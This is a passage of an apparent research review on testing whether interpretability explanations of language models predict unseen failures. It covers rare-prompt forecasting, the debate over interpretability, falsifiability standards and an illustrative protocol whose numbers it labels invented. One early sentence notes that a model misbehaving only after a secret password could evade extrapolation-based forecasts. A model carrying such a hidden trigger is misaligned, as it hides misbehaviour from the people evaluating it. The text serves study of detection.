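Each time the prompts become ten times rarer, the chance of a bad response becomes ten times higher. If the pattern continues, one prompt in a million will produce the bad response at least a tenth of the time. The tester would almost certainly not have seen that response by running each of her 1,000 prompts once. She can also later sample many more prompts, which could clearly show the forecast to be wrong if the worst ones are not as bad as predicted.

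This approach needs no theory of why the model misbehaves, so it is easy to apply to many kinds of behaviour. The paper's method is intended for broader classes of behaviour than earlier work, which forecast the chance of a model producing one specific token. But it assumes that rare prompts continue a pattern visible in ordinary ones. If a model misbehaves only after a secret password, and nothing like the password occurs in the sample, the measured probabilities may show no sign of the problem. The method also estimates how often a failure will happen, but may not identify which prompt will cause it.

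### Is it worth studying the parts?

Results like these bear on an argument about where researchers should put their effort. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that language models are complex systems, and that people should study them as meteorologists study the weather, without following every molecule. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and the essay's author doubts that anybody could reduce them to an explanation short enough to understand. Any such explanation would have to leave out unusual cases, where dangerous failures tend to occur.

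The essay also cites the field's record. In one language model, a neuron seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different collection of sentences. A study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, took months to find the components involved in one task, and those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a method of splitting internal activity into features, after disappointing results. The autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

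As an alternative, the essay recommends representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something broad, such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. The author has worked on this method and so has a stake in it. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it isn't behavioural either. The disagreement is over how much internal detail to study, not whether to look inside at all. The successes the essay lists involve changing what a model does, such as making it forget dangerous knowledge, rather than predicting a failure that nobody had seen.

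*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate, discusses a way to test an explanation of part of a model. Researchers replace that part with a program that does only what the explanation says, then measure how much of the part's contribution to predicting text survives. The participants put the figure at 10 to 20 per cent for induction heads, which continue repeated text. One of the best-explained heads in GPT-2 small reaches 77 per cent with a loose version of its explanation, but only 30 to 40 per cent with a more specific one.

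A sceptic wants an explanation of a large model to recover something like 99 per cent of the model's performance. By his rough calculation, an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98 per cent would describe a system no better than GPT-3.5, and so might leave out whatever made GPT-4 worth worrying about. A defender replies that an explanation can be useful if it covers one important part of what a model does. He thinks the two models differ mainly in a few crucial places, and that some of the missing performance comes from damage done by the ablation itself. He also sees induction heads as evidence that models have an underlying structure people can understand, even if it is messy. The two sides are closer than the essay suggests, since the sceptic thinks the field deserves some funding and wants its researchers to try useful tasks and compare their results with other methods.

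Gurnee and colleagues found the `@@` failure with an incomplete account of line breaking, so finding a failure doesn't require 99 per cent coverage. Showing that no others remain might require that much, and the defender agrees that proving a model safe by listing all its features would require about 99.9 per cent. The essay's worry about unusual cases therefore applies much more to ruling failures out than to finding them. The `@@` case also counts against studying only broad representations. The curve on which Haiku stores the character count is one such representation, but the behaviour of particular attention heads led the researchers to `@@`.

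The studies described here cannot settle the question, because none compared forecasts of the same model's failures by researchers who study behaviour and researchers who study internals. McCoy and colleagues did not compare their predictions with those of anyone who had examined GPT-4's internals. Zhou and colleagues compared their ratings only with predictors that read the question. Nobody in the `@@` study asked a programmer to name disruptive strings first. The closest comparisons are Huang and colleagues' experiments, in which a known mechanism predicted errors better on average than output confidence did, and the study in which AI agents gained nothing from tools for reading a model's internals. Both involved judging cases that somebody else had already chosen.

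### Where a mechanism should have the advantage

Knowing the mechanism should help most when several rules fit everything the model has done so far, as counting and nesting do for the bracket models. It is less of an advantage if someone has already thought of both rules, because they can tell them apart by running the model on `())(`. Looking inside the model is worth the trouble when nobody has thought of the second rule, or when running the test would be dangerous or expensive.

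Knowing the mechanism can also help when a failure is rare, but only for certain failures. The addition model has trouble with long chains of carries, which occur in so few random sums that a small test would probably miss the problem, though a schoolteacher might still guess that such sums are hard. If a failure is the extreme end of something that varies smoothly across ordinary prompts, extrapolation may estimate its frequency well enough. Knowing the mechanism is more likely to help when the input that causes the failure is rare and unlike anything in the sample, as a password would be.

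The clearest advantage is with triggers that have no visible connection to the task. McCoy and colleagues' theory might suggest that any odd pair of characters would disturb a model slightly, because it makes the text less probable, but it gives no reason to expect `@@` to be much worse than most of the other 179 strings. An ability profile would not help either, because inserting `@@` hardly changes what the task requires.

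For other failures, knowing the mechanism adds little to the prediction. GPT-4 gave the wrong birthday for most people whom the web rarely mentions, and counting the mentions was enough to predict that. A complete account of how the model retrieves a date would not show which dates it had never learned, unless someone also searched its memory for each one. The same is probably true when a model fails because a task is too hard for it, or when many parts each contribute a little to the error.

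Mechanistic theories are also harder to use than behavioural ones when models change quickly or their owners keep the weights private. McCoy and colleagues published their tests of o1 within about two months of its preview release, although OpenAI disclosed neither the model's weights nor the text of its reasoning. To repeat the `@@` prediction on a new model, someone would first have to find out whether that model counts characters in the same way.

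## What makes a prediction a good test of understanding?

A researcher who wants to repeat the `@@` experiment on a new model should decide beforehand what would count as success. Several groups have published standards for explanations of neural networks that can help, and one of these standards directly covers failures that nobody has looked for yet.

### Published standards

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that interpretability researchers relied too heavily on intuition, which had already led to some misleading conclusions. Lee and colleagues summarise one of their criticisms, that heatmaps of a network's attention help people form ideas about a model but often don't give them a hypothesis that a test could refute. Leavitt and Morcos strengthened one weak hypothesis in stages, adding a causal test, a rival explanation and a baseline.

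A hypothesis is falsifiable if some possible result would show that it is wrong. "This attention head helps with grammar" is barely falsifiable, because almost any change after removing the head would seem to support it. A clearly falsifiable version is "Without this head, the model will write 'the keys is' in at least half of these sentences", because a lower rate would show that it is wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, require any mechanistic explanation to be falsifiable, then ask how to choose between two explanations that both meet this requirement. In one such case, two teams studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that both looked valid but contradicted each other.

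Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer with a list of virtues taken from the philosophy of science, two of which correspond to fitting and predicting. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation assigns to the data its makers already had, and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to data they could not have used. They give their top mark for fruitfulness only when someone has deliberately looked for cases that might break the explanation. By this standard, running a bracket model on `())(` would earn a higher mark than running it on another 200,000 ordinary strings.

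An explanation needs to be more than accurate and falsifiable. A complete record of every calculation a network performs on an input explains the output with perfect accuracy, and anyone can check it. But the record is as complicated as the network, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it provides no novel predictions.

Lee and colleagues want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is reproducible if researchers keep finding the same mechanism when they repeat the analysis or slightly change the conditions. It is predictive if it specifies what will happen in circumstances that nobody has tried. Lee and colleagues argue that falsifiability and reproducibility are not enough. In their translation example, "doctor neuron" and "male neuron" are both reproducible readings of the same neuron, and only their different predictions about female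 doctors can distinguish the two readings.

They rate four families of methods. The only family not introduced earlier is concept bottleneck models, which are networks that must make their decisions through concepts that human experts have labelled.

| Method family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
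| Attention patterns | no | no | no |
| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

None of the four methods meets all three standards, but these ratings are too coarse to judge a particular experiment, so it makes more sense to rate individual predictions than methods. For example, attention patterns meet none of the standards, yet Gurnee and colleagues arrived at `@@` by examining where attention heads attended, and Li and colleagues used attention heads to predict which bracket models would check nesting.

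For small models, researchers can prove something about all inputs instead of sampling new ones. In the compact proofs method, they turn an explanation of the model into a proof that the model gets at least a certain share of answers right. A better explanation should allow a higher guaranteed score, a shorter proof, or both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider this method promising but say nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

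A long list of criteria can still omit the ones that matter for prediction. The unsigned web page *Case Study* applies 27 criteria to an explanation of a one-layer network that adds numbers on a circular scale, like a clock face. It finds one serious weakness: nobody knows whether larger networks work the same way. None of the 27 criteria covers whether a prediction was made before its test or how many predictions failed.

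### Settling the prediction first

Seven criteria for a good predictive test follow from these standards and from the experiments on brackets, names, line breaks and ciphers. Three concern what researchers should do before running anything.

Researchers should write the prediction down before the test, so that they can't adjust it to the result. This follows from the published standards, since a prediction adjusted afterwards is only fitted to the result. For example, Lee and colleagues suggest looking for failures where a model's representations of two concepts overlap, but "overlap" could mean the angle between two sets of directions, the number of dimensions involved, or the distance between two clouds of points. Each measure implies different failures, so someone who chose a measure after seeing the failures could probably find one that matched.

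*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that studies one component of a circuit at a time and proposes what it does. Before each test, the agent has to write down its prediction, the procedure, and the results that would support or refute the hypothesis. This requirement does not guarantee a good test. On 84 small circuits whose workings the researchers knew, the agent's best average score for describing components was 0.59 out of 1, and common problems included incomplete test plans and code that did not run.

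Researchers should also write out how the prediction follows from the mechanism. For the names task, they can write that the model discards repeated names, so it has nothing left to output when both names repeat. Nobody could write such an explanation for the five general attention statistics that predicted nesting in Li and colleagues' bracket models. The forecasts based on those statistics were good, but they didn't support any particular account of how the models work.

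Writing out the derivation also reveals when someone got a forecast by running the model rather than by reasoning from the explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* requires explanations to have no unexplained gaps between cause and effect. We infer from the cases that the step from explanation to forecast should meet the same requirement.

The last step in preparing the test is to record a rival forecast. Popper, Leavitt and Morcos, and Lee and colleagues all want an explanation to do better than its rivals, but they don't require anyone to write one down. The reason to require a written rival forecast comes from the `@@` study, where nobody asked an informed outsider for a forecast beforehand. Researchers who imagine one after seeing the results will tend to make it too weak if they like the mechanism and too strong if they don't.

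### What should fail, and by what route

A useful prediction names the inputs that will fail and describes the failure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this precision. In their example of a falling object, "it will fall" allows many more outcomes than "it will accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared". McCoy and colleagues' theory was precise when it implied that GPT-4 would decode "owl" as "own". Their third hypothesis was not precise, because it held only that unusual inputs sometimes cause trouble.

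Judging from the cases, the prediction should also name similar inputs that will not fail. Wang and colleagues could blame the failure on the repeated name, and not just on the extra sentence, only because they had also tried an extra sentence that repeated the other name.

If a mechanism causes a failure, then correcting the faulty component should make the failure disappear. Lee and colleagues set a similar standard, saying that a claim about a cause needs a stable unit and predictable effects. They say many proposed features don't meet this standard. Altering one feature may change several behaviours at once, or change a behaviour on one input but not on a similar one, and several features may appear to control the same behaviour.

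The cases again show that the test should be applied to the failure itself as well as to the model's successes. The heads in Li and colleagues' question models predicted a model's rule but had little effect on it. Zhang and colleagues undid many of GPT-2 small's errors by correcting the information that selected heads received, which is closer to what a predicted failure needs.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes two ways an explanation can agree with a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's own. Correctly predicting a failure shows that the explanation is behaviourally faithful on a new input, but testing whether it is explanatorily faithful requires a correction experiment or something like it.

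### Counting the misses

Researchers who report only their successful predictions can make any mechanism look good. Suppose someone derives 20 predicted failures from a worthless theory, each with a 10 per cent chance of happening anyway. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. A paper that described only a successful prediction would look like the `@@` study.

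The same problem can arise from good scientific practice. When a test refutes a hypothesis, Khan and colleagues' agent revises it and tries again. The hypothesis that finally passes may be the fourth or fifth, and a reader needs to know about the others. Selective reporting is an old complaint about interpretability research, but none of the reports on predicted-failure experiments gives the number of predictions the researchers derived and dropped. The lesson that researchers should count them all therefore comes mostly from this omission.

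The result should also hold on other prompts. This requirement applies Lee and colleagues' reproducibility standard to failures. The main `@@` test does not meet it because it used only one passage.

### A protocol with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher has studied a model that wraps prose at a fixed width, much as Haiku does. Her account of how it works implies that a certain two-character marker will make the model restart its character count and miss the next line break.

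She collects 120 passages that vary in subject and width, and checks that the model breaks the line correctly in each. A program then randomly divides them into three groups of 40.

- In one group she inserts the marker where her account implies that the model will miss the break.
- In the control group she inserts, at the same kinds of position, a two-character string that the counting heads should ignore.
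- The last group goes to forecasters who understand language models and can see this model's ordinary output, but know nothing about its internals. They may insert any two characters anywhere in the line, and they try to make the model miss the break.

Before running the passages, she writes down her derivation and defines a failure as any case where the newline is no longer the most likely next token. For the prediction to pass, she also requires at least 24 failures among the passages with the marker and at most 8 among the controls. A program can score the results. If people had to judge them, they should not know which group a passage came from. Khan and colleagues had two people rate their agents' explanations without knowing which model had written each one.

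| Inputs | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Marker inserted, predicted to fail | 28 of 40 | 70% |
| Matched controls | 6 of 40 | 15% |
| Chosen by the forecasters | 10 of 40 | 25% |

The marker caused 55 percentage points more failures than the control string, with a margin of error of about 18 points. Since the passages were similar and only the inserted string differed, this shows that the marker itself matters and the model doesn't just fail on any odd characters. If any insertion causes about 6 failures in 40, then about 22 of the 28 failures with the marker depend on this particular string. If 26 of the controls had failed, her prediction would still have come true, but she would have learned very little about counting from it.

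The gap between 28 and 10 shows that her account led to failures that informed people mostly missed without it. If the forecasters had caused 27 failures, the account might still be correct, but nobody would have needed it to find the problem. The comparison is weak if the forecasters are weak, as three volunteers with ten minutes to spare would be. She should also check which strings they chose. If most of their 10 successes came from the same marker, some of them had guessed the trigger without looking inside the model.

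The forecasters did 10 points better than the controls, but the margin of error is about 17 points, so the difference could easily be luck. She would need about 250 passages in each group to reliably detect a real difference of that size, and 40 is enough only because she expects a large effect.

None of these comparisons shows that the failures depend on the counting heads. To test that, she goes back to the 28 failures and stops those heads from attending to the marker. Suppose this restores the correct line break in 21 cases, but doing the same to an equal number of other heads restores it in only 2. Most of the failures would then depend on the heads she named, and about a quarter would have some further cause. She also has to try the change on passages where no line break is due, because if the model outputs a newline there too, the change hasn't corrected anything.

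She chose these passages to make the model fail, so the 70 per cent is not an estimate of how often it makes mistakes in ordinary use. To estimate that, she would have to count how often the marker appears in real text.

### When a predicted failure does not happen

The model broke the line correctly in 12 of the 40 passages with the marker. Those 12 cases refute her account if it implied that the marker always disrupts the count badly enough to prevent a break, but not if it implied only that this usually happens, which is why she needed a pass mark. Even 3 failures out of 40 would not have shown exactly what was wrong with her account.

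The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why in the early twentieth century. To derive a prediction from a hypothesis, a scientist also needs assumptions about her instruments, the starting conditions and whatever else might interfere. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but she can't tell which from the failure alone. For Uranus, the false assumption was that astronomers knew all the planets, while for Mercury the error was in Newton's laws.

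The researcher's assumptions might include these:

- The model receives the marker as one token, as it did in the text she studied, and does not merge it with a neighbouring character.
- The counting heads respond to the marker in prose as they do in code.
- No other heads take over when the count goes wrong.

A prediction can be false even when the account of the model behind it is true. In GPT-2 small, for example, the name mover heads do copy the name, but anyone who had predicted that the model would fail without them would have been wrong, because backup heads take over.

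According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers who use a sparse autoencoder assume that a model represents concepts as directions in its activity and uses only a few of them at a time. With some versions of the method, they also assume that a feature is rarely both weak and important. If a prediction based on such features fails, the model may not store the relevant information in that form.

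A miss still counts against the mechanism, and we can calculate how much. Suppose the researcher gives her mechanism a probability of 0.6 and separately estimates the probability that all her other assumptions are correct. The predicted failure should occur with probability 0.95 if the mechanism and all the other assumptions are correct, and with probability 0.2 if any of them is wrong. The table shows the probability she should give the mechanism after one miss.

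| Probability that the other assumptions hold | Mechanism before the miss | Mechanism after the miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 44% |

For the middle row, the total probability of a miss is 0.48 × 0.05 + 0.52 × 0.8 = 0.44. The probability that the mechanism is right and the prediction still misses is 0.48 × 0.05 + 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.12. The mechanism is therefore right in about 27 per cent of misses (0.12 / 0.44).

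A wrong prediction is therefore informative only if the other assumptions behind it were secure. The researcher can check some of them before the main test, for example by looking at how the model divides the marker into tokens. If she checks them only after a wrong prediction, she will probably look harder for a mistake than she would have after a correct one.

### When a repair is ad hoc

When a prediction fails, researchers often keep the proposed mechanism and add something to explain the exception. Some of these repairs are good science, such as proposing the unseen planet that turned out to be Neptune. Others are ad hoc, meaning that they only save the theory.

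Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a test from the philosopher Samuel Schindler. A repair is ad hoc if it makes the awkward result more likely, and if neither the original explanation nor background knowledge gives any reason to believe it. They measure the second condition like this:

adhocness = P(repair) − P(repair | explanation and background knowledge)

Suppose the researcher notices that in 9 of her 12 misses, the marker came near the start of the line. She proposes that the model did restart its count in those cases, but lost too few characters for the restart to matter. If this repair had a probability of 0.2 on its own and 0.7 given her account of counting, its adhocness would be 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. Now suppose she notices instead that 9 of the 12 passages were about chemistry, and proposes that the marker doesn't work in chemistry passages. A passage's subject plays no role in her account,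 so the account might lower the probability of this repair from 0.2 to 0.1, which would make its adhocness 0.1.

The formula is stricter than the verbal description. A repair that her account neither supports nor opposes would score zero, although most people would call it ad hoc. Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, so the score is more useful for comparing two repairs than for rejecting one on its own.

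Even the sensible repair was fitted to the misses, since she thought of it by looking at them. To test it, she needs new passages with the marker early in some lines and late in others, and a new prediction for both positions. McCoy and colleagues ran this kind of check on their explanation of o1's results, but Zhou and colleagues' explanation of why their forecasts were weaker for reasoning models still needs one.

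An explanation can also be too easy to repair after a prediction fails. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an example from the physicist David Deutsch. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves whenever her daughter visits the underworld. The myth is falsifiable, and false, because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, whereas the seasons in Australia are the reverse of those in Greece. But a believer could replace the goddess, the daughter or the reason for the visit and still predict one winter a year. The true explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis, can't be altered so freely, because changing the direction of the tilt would predict the wrong seasons.

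They score an explanation by taking the logarithm of its accuracy and subtracting its complexity, and they call it hard to vary if no small change would raise that score. This is close to Akaike's method for comparing curves. They worry that sparse autoencoders do badly by this standard, because researchers tend to add features, or let more of them be active together, without a clear reason. Each such change makes it easier to accommodate whatever the model does next.

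### The cases compared

The final table applies the seven criteria to the main experiments. "Fixed first" relies on the researchers' own account of the order of events. "Failures and non-failures" means the prediction described both what would go wrong and which similar cases would be fine. In the two studies by Li and colleagues, those cases include whole models as well as inputs. A dash means the researchers made no claim about the model's parts.

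Several of the scores are debatable. The `@@` prediction gets "partly" for its rival forecast because the other 179 strings allow a comparison with random choice, but not with an informed person's choice. It also gets "partly" for the named part because the heads' attention moved to the marker, but nobody moved it back. Wang and colleagues did not trace their predicted failure through the circuit, though later work by Nainani and colleagues gives some evidence about the route. The bracket heads get "partly" for the named part because the effect of removing them depended on how the researchers sorted them.

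Where the table has "yes" for a rival forecast, the rival was a program or a simple signal, such as the model's confidence, not a person. The marks are not worth adding up, because one "no" can matter more than several "yes" marks. The heads in the question models do well on most criteria, but the "no" for the named part means that they don't explain anything about how those models form questions.

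| Experiment | Fixed first | Derivation written out | Rival forecast | Failures and non-failures | Runs through the named part | Misses counted | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues: `@@` and line breaks | yes | yes | partly | partly | partly | unclear | partly |
| Wang and colleagues: both names repeated | yes | yes | no | yes | partly | unclear | yes |
| Huang and colleagues: errors on changed prompts | yes | partly | yes | partly | partly | yes | yes |
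| Li and colleagues: heads in bracket models | partly | partly | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| Li and colleagues: heads in question models | yes | partly | partly | yes | no | yes | yes |
| McCoy and colleagues: rare tasks and answers | yes | yes | partly | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Zhou and colleagues: ratings of demands | yes | partly | yes | partly | – | yes | yes |
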